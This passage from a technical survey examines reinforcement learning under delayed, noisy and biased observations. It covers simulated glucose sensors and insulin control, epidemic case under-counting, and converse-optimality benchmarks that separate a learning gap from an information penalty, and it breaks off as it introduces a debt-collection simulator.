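| Action noise | BPQL | VDPO | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,176 | 3,478 | 2,382 |
| 5% | 1,329 | 709 | 2,095 |
| 10% | 550 | 182 | 2,344 |
| 25% | 111 | 77 | 1,057 |

ACDA would have come last in a test on the ordinary deterministic robot. Across the five robots and the three simulated delay processes, ACDA beat both BPQL and VDPO in 8 of 15 cases without noise, and in 14 of 15 with 5% noise. This fits the boat example, because fresh information is more useful when the future is uncertain.

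Individual scores are less reliable than this overall pattern. ACDA's returns on Hopper have standard deviations of about 1,000. VDPO's noise-free scores mostly come from one episode repeated ten times, because its code always starts from the same state. Wikman and colleagues attribute some irregular results to chance, and think that more test episodes and several trained policies per setting would remove them.

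### Late images and missing observations

With camera images, the agent can't just use the newest observation and discard the rest. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adapts DreamerV3's world model to images that arrive late and out of order. The adapted agent, DA-Dreamer, estimates the state one step at a time, using the image from each past step if it has arrived and the model's prediction if it hasn't. When a missing image arrives, the agent goes back to that step and recalculates everything after it.

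They tested it on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and cut the episodes to 50 steps so that lost time would matter. One baseline, "Memoryless", treats the newest image available as if it were current. Another, "Wait", sends zero actions until a new image arrives. The success rates were:

| Task | Memoryless, delay 0–5 | DA-Dreamer, delay 0–5 | Memoryless, delay about 20 | DA-Dreamer, delay about 20 |
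|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 99% | 90% | 12% | 91% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 69% | 97% | 5% | 45% |
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

With delays of 0 to 5 steps, Wait always closed the drawer but succeeded in only 5% of the reaching episodes and never in the other two tasks. The drawer task is a poor test of how agents handle delay, since even an agent that ignored a delay of 20 steps always succeeded. On the other three tasks, the long delay clearly hurt Memoryless, and DA-Dreamer recovered much or all of the loss.

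When Karamzade and colleagues also added action noise to these tasks, with a delay of about ten steps, DA-Dreamer's lead was small on three of the four. For example, DA-Dreamer pressed the button in 49% of episodes and Memoryless did so in 47%. The smaller lead isn't necessarily due to the noise, because the delay was also shorter than in the table's last two columns.

On HalfCheetah with delays of 0 to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer's return fell from 4,985 without noise to 3,400 with noise of variance 0.2. If the actions run from −1 to 1, this noise is slightly stronger than the 20% level in the BPQL test. Without scores for an undelayed agent at the same noise level, we can't tell how much of the fall comes from the delay.

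Karamzade and colleagues also tested directly whether agents benefit from fresher information. They trained agents on six MuJoCo tasks with delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested them with delays of 0 to 10. DA-Dreamer did much better with the shorter delays. The DCAC algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Bouteiller, Ramstedt and colleagues, 2020) hardly improved, and neither did a version of Dreamer that receives the late observations as a plain stack. Karamzade and colleagues remark that if shorter delays don't help, one could simply lengthen every delay to the maximum, as a conservative agent does.

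In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested random delays of 1 to 5 steps on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Their agent, CausalDreamer, divides the readings into groups, such as positions and velocities, and learns how the groups affect one another. It also learns which of its recent actions best explains the latest change. With delays, it had the best overall results, ahead of DreamerV3, SAC and CWM, which also has a causal model.

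This is weaker evidence about handling delay than it seems, because CausalDreamer was already slightly ahead of DreamerV3 on most tasks without a delay, and none of the three baselines was designed for delays. Zhao and colleagues mention no added noise, so the experiment has the same limitation as other tests on deterministic robots.

Their wrapper can also repeat some observations and skip others, because at each step it draws a new delay and shows the agent the observation of that age. Each observation has five chances to appear, each with a probability of one fifth, so about a third (0.8⁵ = 0.33) never reach the agent. In the experiments of Karamzade and colleagues, by contrast, every observation arrives exactly once if the episode lasts long enough. Neto (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, names such differences between delay models as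 one reason why results from different studies are hard to compare.

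## Simulated glucose sensors and epidemic counts: readings that are wrong in one direction

An agent that knows how late its readings are can make up for the delay by remembering its own actions, and it can average out noise if the state changes slowly. Neither method corrects bias, and biased readings can look normal even when a glucose sensor reads high all night or a health agency learns of only one infection in four.

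### Four kinds of bias

The boat from the first section, which the agent tries to hold at position 0, is enough to tell four cases apart:

- **Fixed offset:** o_t = x_t + b, with the same b in every episode.
- **Offset per episode:** o_t = x_t + b, with a new b each time an episode starts, as when a patient puts on a new sensor.
- **Drift:** o_t = x_t + b_t, where b_t changes gradually during the episode.
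- **Proportional under-counting:** o_t = k x_t, with k between 0 and 1.

An offset of 2 metres raises the average cost of the earlier agent, which plays a_t = −o_t, from 1 to 5. A sensor drift of 0.1 metres per step takes the boat 10 metres off the mark within 100 steps, while the reading stays close to 0. Under-counting by half does far less harm, because the reading is still 0 when the boat is on the mark. The agent corrects half of each error, and its average cost is 1.33. Under-counting is more dangerous when an agent acts only once a count passes some threshold, as in an epidemic.

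### What the readings can reveal

Write y_t = x_t + b for the position that the sensor shows. Adding b to both sides of the boat's equation gives

y_(t+1) = y_t + a_t + w_t

This is the original equation, and b has dropped out of it. A boat at 3 with an accurate sensor and a boat at 1 with an offset of 2 give the same reading now, and the same later readings with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. Longer episodes and larger networks therefore don't help the agent tell the two apart.

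Information about the starting state helps the agent estimate the offset. If every episode begins exactly on the mark, the first reading equals the offset, and the agent only has to store it. Suppose instead that starting positions follow a bell curve around the mark with variance 1, and offsets follow one around zero with variance 4. The best estimate of the offset is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the first reading, so a first reading of 3 gives an estimate of 2.4.

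That estimate has an error variance of 0.8, which later readings never reduce. The best long-run cost is therefore 1.8, compared with 5 for an agent that ignores the offset. If the starting positions have a variance of 100, the first reading gives very little information about the offset, and the best long-run cost is 4.85.

Drift and under-counting leave more evidence. If the waves average to zero, a steady drift appears as a trend that the agent's own moves don't explain. A drift of 0.1 per step is small beside the waves, so the agent needs several hundred steps to measure it even roughly. It also has to know that there is no current, because a current would produce the same trend. Under-counting changes how much the reading shifts when the agent acts. If the agent moves the boat by 1 metre and the reading changes by half a metre on average, k is 1/2.

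### How rewards and normalisation remove the difficulty

A reward computed from the true state can reveal a constant offset in the readings. Suppose each reading of a boat's position x is 2 too high, and the agent also sees a penalty of x². If the reading is 5 and the penalty is 9, the boat is at 3 or −3, so the offset is 2 or 8. If the next reading is 1 and the penalty is 1, the offset is 0 or 2. Only 2 fits both steps. An agent with memory that receives the reward as an input can therefore find the offset in two steps, though it could never do so from the readings alone. On a real machine this reward is often unavailable, because computing it requires knowing the true state.

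The way the reward is computed also matters when the agent receives it only during training. If the tester computes it from the true state and the readings have a fixed offset of 2, the agent learns the policy −(o_t − 2) by trial and error, because that policy earns the most reward. If the tester computes it from the biased reading, the policy −o_t scores best. The recorded cost of that policy is 1 but its true cost is 5, so a test of bias has to compute the final score from the true state.

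Normalisation can also remove bias from the readings before they reach the agent, making the agent appear robust to bias it never received. Many training programs subtract the running average of all readings so far from each new one, then divide by their standard deviation. A fixed offset raises the readings and their average equally, so the network receives almost the same inputs as it would without the offset. Dividing by the standard deviation similarly removes a constant under-counting factor.

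Normalisation doesn't help in the same way if the offset first appears in testing. If the program uses the fixed average from training, the whole offset reaches the network. If it keeps updating the average, m, the agent plays a_t = −(o_t − m), and the next reading is m + w_t. The agent's steering therefore keeps the boat's readings around the old average, so the average has no tendency to move towards the offset and normalisation doesn't remove the error.

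### Changing the offset between training and testing

The boat's long-run costs show which combinations really test an agent. The last row assumes that the agent has memory and that the starting positions have variance 1.

| Offset in training | Offset in testing | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| None | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | None | 5 |
| New in each episode, variance 4 | New in each episode, variance 4 | 1.8 |

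In the second row, the agent learns the offset, so the test can't distinguish a biased sensor from an accurate one. Adding an offset only in testing shows how much damage an unexpected bias does. Using a new offset in each episode shows whether the agent can estimate the bias, if something in the task makes this possible. Randomising the starting position widely may remove the only clue to the bias.

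The benchmarks in the earlier sections test bias much less often than noise. The Real-World RL Suite and POBAX leave out offsets and drift. Robust-Gymnasium allows them, but its main experiment on disturbed readings used zero-mean errors. The clearest exceptions are the two smaller studies with a robot hand and a pole-balancing task.

### How a simulated glucose sensor goes wrong

Medical simulators have more reason to include bias. People with type 1 diabetes can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to dose it themselves. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), too little insulin leads to chronic complications, and too much can cause coma or death. A continuous glucose monitor, worn on the body, gives a reading every five minutes, which a controller can use to adjust an insulin pump.

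Researchers usually train such controllers on the UVA/Padova model, a set of equations that describe how glucose and insulin move through the gut, the blood and other tissue. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal tests in the development of controllers, according to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025). Jinyu Xie's simglucose (2018) is an open-source Python version for reinforcement learning.

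Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a newer simulator, GlucoSim, on the same model. They adapted its 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults) from simglucose. The agent receives only a sensor reading, which differs from the true blood glucose in several ways.

The first is a lag. The sensor measures glucose under the skin, G_s, which follows blood glucose, G_b, according to

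dG_s/dt = k (G_b − G_s)

When blood glucose falls at a steady rate r, the value under the skin settles r/k above the blood value. If 1/k is 10 minutes and glucose falls by 2 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) per minute, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. When glucose rises at the same rate, it reads 20 mg/dL too low. The lag therefore acts as a bias whose direction depends on the trend, and it makes a patient whose glucose is falling look safer than they are.

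GlucoSim then applies a slowly changing scale error, between 0.9 and 1.1, to imitate poor calibration. It also adds random noise, repeats the last value when the signal drops out, and limits readings to between 40 and 400 mg/dL. The scale error can defeat GlucoSim's safety rule, which blocks insulin doses when the sensor reads below 70, the usual limit for low glucose. With a scale of 1.1, a true value of 65 reads as 71.5, so GlucoSim allows the dose.

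Kwon and colleagues also describe the sensor noise as "colored", meaning that neighbouring errors resemble each other. Averaging readings therefore reduces the error less than it would if the errors were independent. If the correlation between neighbouring errors were 0.7 and shrank by the same factor with each further step, averaging the twelve readings in an hour would reduce the error less than averaging three independent ones. In the time an agent has to choose a dose, it can hardly distinguish an error that lasts for hours from an offset.

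### Insulin control with simulated patients

Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits while learning. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. Each agent trained on one patient and was then tested for seven simulated days on nine others from the same age group. The main measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For seven of the eight algorithms, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new patients than on the training patients. With CPO, for example, it fell from 87% to 77%. The eighth algorithm stayed below 40% on both groups.

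These losses come from a change of patient. The simulator included sensor error throughout, and the team didn't vary it separately, so the results don't show how much the error reduces time in range. A tester could easily measure this in GlucoSim by running the same policies on the same patients with the scale held at 1, then at 1.1.

The team also added a "shield", which predicts glucose over the next two hours and discourages doses that would take it out of range. On type 2 patients with pumps, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points. Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield keeps glucose above 70 with a stated probability, as long as the prediction is rarely too high by more than a set margin. In the experiments, the shield used a limit of 80, which leaves a margin of 10. But the prediction starts from the last observed value. If the true level is 100 and the sensor reads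 10% too high, the sensor error uses up the whole margin, even if the prediction model adds no error.

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses simglucose, the agent's state consists of the latest sensor reading, the carbohydrates eaten, the insulin still active and the time of day, so the agent can't compare the latest reading with earlier ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* instead aims to infer meals that the patient hasn't announced. This is useful with an accurate sensor, but a sensor that drifts upwards can produce the same rising readings as a meal. An agent that mistakes the drift for food will give insulin that the patient doesn't need.

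### A second instrument

*DiabAgent* (Li, Li and colleagues, November 2026), from a group at Tsinghua University, describes SweetBench, a benchmark of 212 tasks with simulated type 1 diabetes patients. Most of the tasks are built for language-model agents that operate an insulin pump for three days. Thirty-six tasks focus on sensor errors, including false-high readings, false-low readings, wrong calibration and gaps in the signal. Another six combine a failing pump with a sensor that drifts upwards. Judging by the task descriptions, 30 of the 212 tasks, or about 14%, contain a deliberate error in one direction.

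The benchmark computes its score from the true glucose, which the agent never sees. Half the score comes from time between 4 and 8 mmol/L (about 72 to 144 mg/dL), 35% from avoiding low glucose, and 15% from keeping glucose steady. Over all the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, deciding once an hour. OpenAPS, an open-source controller that follows fixed rules every 15 minutes, scored 71.2, and the other four language models scored less than OpenAPS. Two episodes show how differently a biased sensor can work out:

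| Episode | Controller | Score | Time in 4–8 mmol/L | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads too high | Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.8 | 68.5% | 3.5% |
| Sensor reads too high | OpenAPS | 48.5 | 57.2% | 11.0% |
| Sensor drifts up, pump leaks | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.4 | 10.7% | 0% |
| Sensor drifts up, pump leaks | OpenAPS | 66.2 | 44.6% | 0% |

In the first episode, a nine-year-old girl repeatedly missed breakfast after a dose of insulin and then exercised. On the first morning the sensor read about 94 mg/dL, but the agent requested a finger-prick measurement, which gave 50. It gave the girl carbohydrate and recorded the discrepancy. The next morning it checked again and found 51 when the sensor read about 91. On the third morning it reduced her insulin before her glucose began to fall.

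The finger-prick meter makes this bias detectable. It works like a second sensor on the boat without the offset, so comparing the two readings once gives an estimate of b. The agent still had to think of using the meter and remember the result. A run without the meter would show how much of the agent's lead depended on it.

The second episode had two hidden faults. An adolescent girl's pump was leaking insulin, and her sensor sometimes drifted upwards. The agent discovered the sensor error with the meter but repeatedly blamed the insulin's weak effect on unreported food or changing insulin needs. After almost 13 hours it replaced the part that connects the pump to the body, which raised insulin delivery from 15% to 100% of the intended amount. The leak returned twice, and the agent didn't replace the part again. Knowing the sensor's bias wasn't enough to identify the leak, because too little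 insulin reaching the body and a greater need for insulin have much the same effect on glucose.

Li and colleagues present these episodes as illustrations, not as estimates of average effects. In a separate experiment on a leaking pump, they compared more frequent decisions with more information. Deciding every 15 minutes instead of every hour raised the score from 55 to 62. Keeping the hourly schedule but adding meal reports and written descriptions of events raised it to 98. They ran each setting only once, but the difference is large and fits the boat example, in which outside knowledge can resolve an ambiguity that remains however many readings are taken.

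### Under-counted and late infections

Case counts are usually too low and out of date. Suppose infections double every week, testing finds one in four, and results arrive a week late. The reported number is then a quarter of last week's infections, or an eighth of this week's. A government that plans to act at 1,000 reported infections will act when there are actually 8,000.

Early in an epidemic, an agent can't tell under-reporting from delay using the counts alone. Nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow by a roughly constant factor g each week, and I_(t+1) = g I_t. If a constant fraction k is reported, the reports also grow by g, and k cancels out, as the boat's offset did. When g = 2, reporting one infection in four gives the same counts as reporting every infection two weeks late. The fraction reported affects the growth of the reports only once many people have become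 immune.

When the epidemic shrinks, the delay raises the reported count, while under-reporting still lowers it. If infections halve every week, last week's number is twice the present one, so a report that includes a quarter of last week's infections shows half the present number. An agent that had learned to multiply reports by eight would now overestimate infections fourfold, although testing hadn't changed. A benchmark that tests only growing epidemics would not reveal this error.

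Reinforcement-learning work on epidemics mostly avoids the problem. *EpidemiOptim*, a toolbox by Colas, Rouillon and colleagues (2020), lets an agent decide each week whether to impose a lockdown on a simulated Paris region. The model distinguishes detected infections from undetected ones, but the agent sees both numbers exactly. A wrapper could create under-counting by hiding the undetected infections, but it would also have to alter the cumulative death toll, which the agent sees as one of the quantities it is meant to minimize. The model sets deaths at exactly 0.5% of the people who are no longer infectious, so multiplying the toll by 200 would reveal how many people had been through the infection.

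*Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* (2020) corrects for delays in case counts. It estimates the number of people infectious now from the cases that officials will confirm over the following days, which it predicts with a model when planning. The estimate leaves out infections that are never confirmed, so the method doesn't correct for under-counting.

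The controllers in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) observe only how many intensive-care beds COVID-19 patients occupy each day. The team argues that hospitals report this number consistently, while test data are missing in many countries and unreliable early in an epidemic. Bed counts are less prone to under-counting than test data, but they lag behind infections because severe illness takes time to develop.

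A filtering algorithm turns the bed counts into a belief about the hidden epidemic, including how fast it is spreading. Every ten days the controller uses that belief to choose one of four levels of restrictions. In simulations of 300 days in England, both of the team's controllers greatly reduced the load on intensive care compared with the government's actual measures. But the simulated bed counts came from the same kind of model that the filter uses, fitted to the real data. The filter's assumptions about the counts were therefore correct by construction, and biased reports would violate them.

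Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, include error in the number of infected people. Two algorithms, DDPG and TD3, choose lockdowns and vaccination drives each week for a simulated community of 1,000. Each algorithm has a plain version and versions with uncertainty in the states, the actions or both. When good masks were plentiful, uncertainty in the states lowered TD3's mean reward from 2.85 to 1.92, but uncertainty in both states and actions raised it to 2.94. For DDPG, uncertainty in the states made little difference, but uncertainty in both lowered the mean reward from 2.94 to 1.95.

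All eight rewards in that scenario were close to either 1.9 or 2.9, so the differences may mostly reflect which training runs happened to find a good policy. The ranking also changed between scenarios. The two versions with uncertain actions came last when good masks were plentiful and first when they were scarce. Gaur and colleagues describe the infection numbers as imprecise, not as systematically low. None of these four studies varies the fraction of infections reported to test the effect on an agent.

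### Seeing only nearby people

*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, November 2025) introduced ContagionRL, a simulator that hides infections according to distance. The agent is one person among 40 others on a 50 × 50 grid whose opposite edges join. At each step it chooses where to move and how strictly to follow precautions such as wearing a mask. The episode ends when the agent becomes infected or after 512 steps.

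Rakhshandehroo and Coombs used PPO to train agents that could see either everyone or only people within a radius of 10, 15 or 20. Each setting had three training seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. At all three radii, agents with limited views stayed uninfected longer than agents that saw everyone, and the differences between the radii weren't statistically significant.

The limited view is a form of under-counting. The simulator replaces the details of anyone outside the radius with zeros, the same values it uses for an uninfected person standing where the agent is. At a radius of 10, the visible circle covers about an eighth of the grid, so the agent sees about five of the 40 people on average.

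However, the people the agent can't see pose no immediate danger, because in the standard settings an infected person more than 10 units away can't infect it. In a real epidemic, an undetected infected person may be nearby. A test closer to real under-reporting would hide the infection status of some nearby people at random.

The reward used information that the agent couldn't see. Its largest component, weighted at 70%, depended mostly on whether the agent moved away from other people. The simulator computed the best direction based on everyone on the grid, so training could favour moves away from people outside the agent's view. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs acknowledge this and compare it to methods that use the full state only in training. The trained policy doesn't receive the reward, so it can't use this extra information during the test. But the experiment doesn't show that an agent could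 learn equally well from local information alone.

The global reward can't by itself explain why the limited agents won, since the agent with the full view trained on the same reward. The cause must lie in training, because an agent that sees everyone could in principle ignore the distant people. The same was true of the recurrent agents that beat better-informed ones on simulated robots. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs suggest that the full view spreads the network's attention over too many people. As evidence, they report the correlation between the agent's movements and the average position of the people it could see. For left-right movement, it was −0.56 with a radius of 10 and −0.22 with the full view, where a negative value means moving away. Some of this difference could arise because an average over 40 scattered people is a poor guide to where the danger is. Training both kinds of agent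 with a reward based only on people within 10 units would show whether the smaller view still helps when the reward is equally local.

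## Tasks built around a known best policy: separating lost information from poor learning

In ContagionRL, agents that saw only nearby people stayed uninfected longer than agents that saw everyone. The better-informed agents must have fallen short of the best possible policy, but nobody can tell by how much because the best possible score is unknown. It is also unknown for most other benchmarks, so an agent can come first in a comparison and still be far from the optimum.

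A full-state reference doesn't solve this, because it uses information the agent never had. With sensor noise of variance 2, the agent steering the boat can achieve an average cost of 2 at best, while a policy that sees the true position achieves 1. The difference looks like a failure to learn, although no amount of training could remove it.

A tester can calculate the best policy exactly when a task is small and its rules are known. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) generates such tasks, with eight states and eight actions in its basic experiments. The tester can also vary one difficulty at a time, such as how late rewards arrive or how often a move leads to a random state. Training DQN for 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one core of a laptop. However, the noise settings affect the transitions and rewards, not the agent's observations, and a robot arm has far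 too many states for an exact calculation.

### Choosing the answer first

With converse optimality, the designer avoids that calculation by first deciding what the best policy should achieve, then building a task in which it does so. Vesna Nevistic and James Primbs worked out the idea for continuous-time systems in 1996. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a general method for building benchmarks.

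The boat gives a small example. This time it pays for fuel, so a step costs x² + 2.25a², and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The waves have variance 1. The value function V(x) is the expected total discounted cost of the best policy from position x, and the designer wants it to be

V(x) = 2x² + 18

The designer still has to decide how the boat moves by itself. Let f(x) be its next position without any action or wave, so that x_(t+1) = f(x_t) + a_t + w_t. If V is correct, taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards costs

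x² + 2.25a² + 0.9 × [2(f(x) + a)² + 2 + 18]

where the 2 on its own comes from the next wave. The cheapest action is a = −(4/9) f(x), which brings the total to x² + f(x)² + 18. This has to equal 2x² + 18, so f(x)² = x².

One solution is f(x) = x, the ordinary boat, whose best policy corrects four ninths of the offset. Another is f(x) = |x|, which makes a boat on the left of the mark jump to the right but has the same value function. The designer can choose the sign separately for each position. When the state consists of several numbers, the designer chooses a rotation instead of a sign, and it can vary from state to state. Ouerdane and colleagues use this freedom to build arms and vehicles that move in complicated ways but have a known best policy.

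Each task comes with a certificate that anyone can check. It uses the Bellman residual, which for a discount of 0.9 is

residual = cost now + 0.9 × expected V at the next state − V at the present state

The residual has to be zero for the best policy's action and must not be negative for any other. If it is never negative, no policy can cost less than V, and if it is zero under the chosen policy, that policy costs exactly V. For the ordinary boat, the residual is 4.05(a + 4x/9)², which meets both conditions. (When costs can grow without limit, the proof also needs conditions on how fast they grow.)

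The software checks the residual on a grid of states and runs the best policy to check that the simulation stays stable. The learning agent has no access to V or the best policy; the tester uses them only for scoring. The check can also catch mistakes. In an experiment on value functions with sharp kinks, one of five planned tasks failed its certificate condition, and Ouerdane and colleagues excluded it from the certified results.

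### Trained agents compared with the optimum

Earlier in 2026, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues had applied the method to tasks with process noise but fully visible states (*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*). They trained five standard algorithms to control jointed arms and a vehicle that responds slowly to commands. The table gives the average excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost, so 0 is optimal and 1 means twice the optimal cost.

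| Task | A2C | DDPG | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, varied starts | 2,360 | 2,290 | 332 | 165 | 58.5 |
| Arm, fixed start | 1,110 | 648 | 64.6 | 1,510 | 1,530 |
| Vehicle | 5,600 | 14,600 | 15.8 | 7,760 | 12,200 |

TD3 ranked first on the arm with varied starts, but its excess cost was 58.5 times the optimal cost, which a ranking alone would not show. On the vehicle, PPO came much closer to the optimum than the other algorithms, but its excess cost still averaged 15.8 times the optimal cost (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 30.7). Ouerdane and colleagues, who report the same results, describe PPO on this task as near the optimum. Ratios to the optimal cost can become very large when that cost is small, so they exaggerate some failures.

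The comparison between algorithms isn't fair even though the optimum is known, because PPO and A2C had many more training steps on the vehicle than the other three. Ibrahim and colleagues say the extra training explains part of PPO's lead.

On the arms, the agents fell further behind the best policy as the motors became stronger. Stronger motors lower the best possible cost, but they also magnify the effect of a wrong command. A tester needs the optimum to see this widening gap, because the agents' returns alone don't show that the best policy has improved.

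### Learning gap and information penalty

Those agents saw the full state, so all of their excess cost came from poor learning. When readings are noisy, biased or late, some of the excess may be unavoidable. Ouerdane and colleagues therefore add a second reference, the best policy that uses only what the agent has observed and done. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(agent) − J(full-state optimum) = [J(agent) − J(best from readings)] + [J(best from readings) − J(full-state optimum)]

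The first bracket is the learning gap, which a better agent could close. The second is the information penalty, which remains even for a perfect learner. POBAX's test for memory improvability compares trained agents, so it can't measure either part exactly.

Calculating the penalty requires the agent's belief. In a linear task with Gaussian noise, the belief is always a bell curve, and the Kalman filter calculates its centre and variance. For the boat it repeats two steps:

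1. **Predict:** add the agent's action to the centre, and add the variance of the waves to the variance.
2. **Correct:** divide the variance by the sum of itself and the sensor's error variance. Move the centre towards the new reading by that fraction of the distance, and reduce the variance by the same fraction.

Suppose the boat starts at an unknown position with mean 0 and variance 2, the sensor noise also has variance 2, and the agent gets one reading before it first acts. As in the first section, each reading halves the variance to 1, and the next wave raises it back to 2. The variance after a reading, E, is therefore always 1.

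In linear tasks with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best policy treats the mean of the belief as the true state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) calls this result by its usual name, the separation principle. The principle makes the penalty easy to derive for the boat without fuel costs, again with a discount of 0.9.

If the agent knew the position x, its best action would be −Kx, where K is the control gain, here 1. An action that differs from this by e metres puts the boat e metres from where the best action would have put it at the next step. This adds e² to that step's expected cost, or 0.9e² after discounting. The weight on the squared error, M, is therefore 0.9.

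The best policy from readings multiplies the centre of its belief by −K. Its action is therefore wrong by K times the error in its estimate, and the average loss per action is K²ME = 0.9. The discounted weights of all the actions, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, add up to 10, so the penalty is 9. In general,

information penalty = trace(K′MKE) / (1 − discount)

When the state has several components, K, M and E are matrices, K′ is K with its rows and columns swapped, and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. (The formula printed by Ouerdane and colleagues has an extra discount factor and an extra matrix from the value function, and would give 8.1 here.)

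Adding up the costs directly confirms the 9. The first step costs 2 under any policy, because the agent hasn't acted yet. After that, the average cost per step is 1 for the full-state policy, 2 for the best policy from readings and 3 for an agent that trusts every reading. The discounted weights of these later steps add up to 9.

| Policy | Total cost | Information penalty | Learning gap | Excess over full-state optimum |
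|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the true position | 11 | none | none | 0% |
| Best from readings | 20 | 9 | 0 | 82% |
| Trusts every reading | 29 | 9 | 9 | 164% |

A perfect learner with the same readings would still have a cost 82% above the full-state reference. The trusting agent's cost is 164% above that reference, but only 45% above the lowest cost achievable with its readings.

The same formula gives the penalty for the boat's other disturbances. The third row assumes starting positions with variance 1, and the last two assume that a late reading is already available at the start.

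| Disturbance | Remaining variance, E | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Known, fixed offset | 0 | 0 |
| New offset in each episode, variance 4 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Delay of one step, with waves | 1 | 9 |
| Delay of one step, calm water | 0 | 0 |

The last row corresponds to a fixed delay in a deterministic simulator such as MuJoCo. Once the first reading has arrived, any further loss is part of the learning gap.

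These figures again assume that the agent doesn't see its costs while it acts. Ouerdane and colleagues include past costs in the agent's history, which can lower the best possible cost. If the costs let the noisy boat's agent work out its exact position one step earlier, E would fall to 2/3 from the second action onwards, and the total cost could fall from 20 to 17.3. A tester who showed the agent its costs but kept 20 as the reference might then find a negative learning gap.

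### Building a task with hidden information

The best policy from readings is easy to find for the boat because two numbers, the centre and variance of the belief, summarise the whole history. Ouerdane and colleagues require a finite summary like this for each partially observed task. It must contain everything in the history that helps to predict the next cost and the next value of the summary. The designer can then treat the summary as the state and build the task around a known value function, as before.

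In Ouerdane and colleagues' construction, the environment hides the summary and shows the agent only the random part of each change. In the boat example, the agent would see the size of each wave but never the boat's position. An agent that knew the starting position and had learned how the boat moves could still work out the boat's position from its own moves and the waves. They recommend keeping the parameters private because someone with access to the source code could copy that calculation.

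The history determines the summary exactly, so a perfect learner would gain nothing from seeing the summary directly. These tasks can therefore measure a learning gap, but they have no information penalty relative to the summary. They resemble the mixed states that Wang, Li and colleagues used to require memory without destroying information.

To show the penalty, Ouerdane and colleagues use a separate linear task in which a noisy sensor measures a position and a speed. They leave the sensor noise and the discount as symbols, so the example doesn't give a numerical value for the penalty. All their results for trained agents come from tasks with a fully visible state.

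The method is harder to apply to realistic sensors. For most nonlinear robots, the belief can take any shape, and no finite list of numbers describes it exactly. The construction also requires random terms that are independent across steps, so a slowly changing sensor error like GlucoSim's would have to become part of the summary. Ouerdane and colleagues present their tasks as a way to diagnose algorithms and say a good score doesn't show that an agent is ready for real use.

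### When training misses a good policy

A learning gap can arise because the agent lacks the memory that the best policy needs, or because training fails to find the best policy the agent could represent. The boat with fuel costs shows the first cause. With sensor noise of variance 2 and a starting variance of 2, the full-state optimum is 22 and the information penalty is 8, so the best policy from readings has a cost of 30. An agent that always corrects the same fraction of its latest reading can reach about 30.8 at best. Lack of memory therefore adds about 0.8 to this agent's learning gap, and any further loss comes from training.

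*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calculates both parts for a linear task in which the agent sees a position exactly but can't see a changing force that pushes it. The reference is the Kalman-filter policy, so the comparison excludes the information penalty. That policy has a cost of 0.199, and the best memoryless policy's cost is 10.4% higher, at 0.220.

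A standard actor-critic algorithm does much worse. According to Gözel's calculation, it settles on a policy that costs 35% more than the best memoryless one, or about 49% more than the Kalman-filter policy. Lack of memory explains only about a fifth of that loss. (Gözel uses "learning gap" for the other four fifths alone.)

The error begins with the critic, the part that estimates future costs. On average, the hidden force pushes the position away from zero as fast as the agent corrects it, so large offsets seem to last. The critic doesn't receive the force as an input, so it attributes this persistence to the position itself and overestimates how steeply future costs rise with the offset, by a factor of 15 at the best memoryless policy. The actor then corrects more and more strongly, and in the calculation it settles at about 15 times the best strength.

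Gözel derived this end point from the average training update but didn't prove that training reaches it. In each of six simulated runs that started from the best memoryless policy, the agent moved away from that policy. After 1.2 million steps, its corrections were about three times too strong and still growing.

In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, changing the lookahead helped, but adding memory didn't. With a longer lookahead, the algorithm counts more steps of actual cost before using the critic's estimate, so the critic's error has less influence on the policy. A tester who saw only the total loss might decide instead that the agent needed a memory.

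## DECODE: a debt-collection simulator with a noisy view of a hidden state

Gözel could split an agent's loss by cause because the task was small and linear. With a larger system, a tester can change one part at a time and measure how the score changes. Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026) built the *DECODE* simulator at Alpha Synthesis Labs for such experiments.

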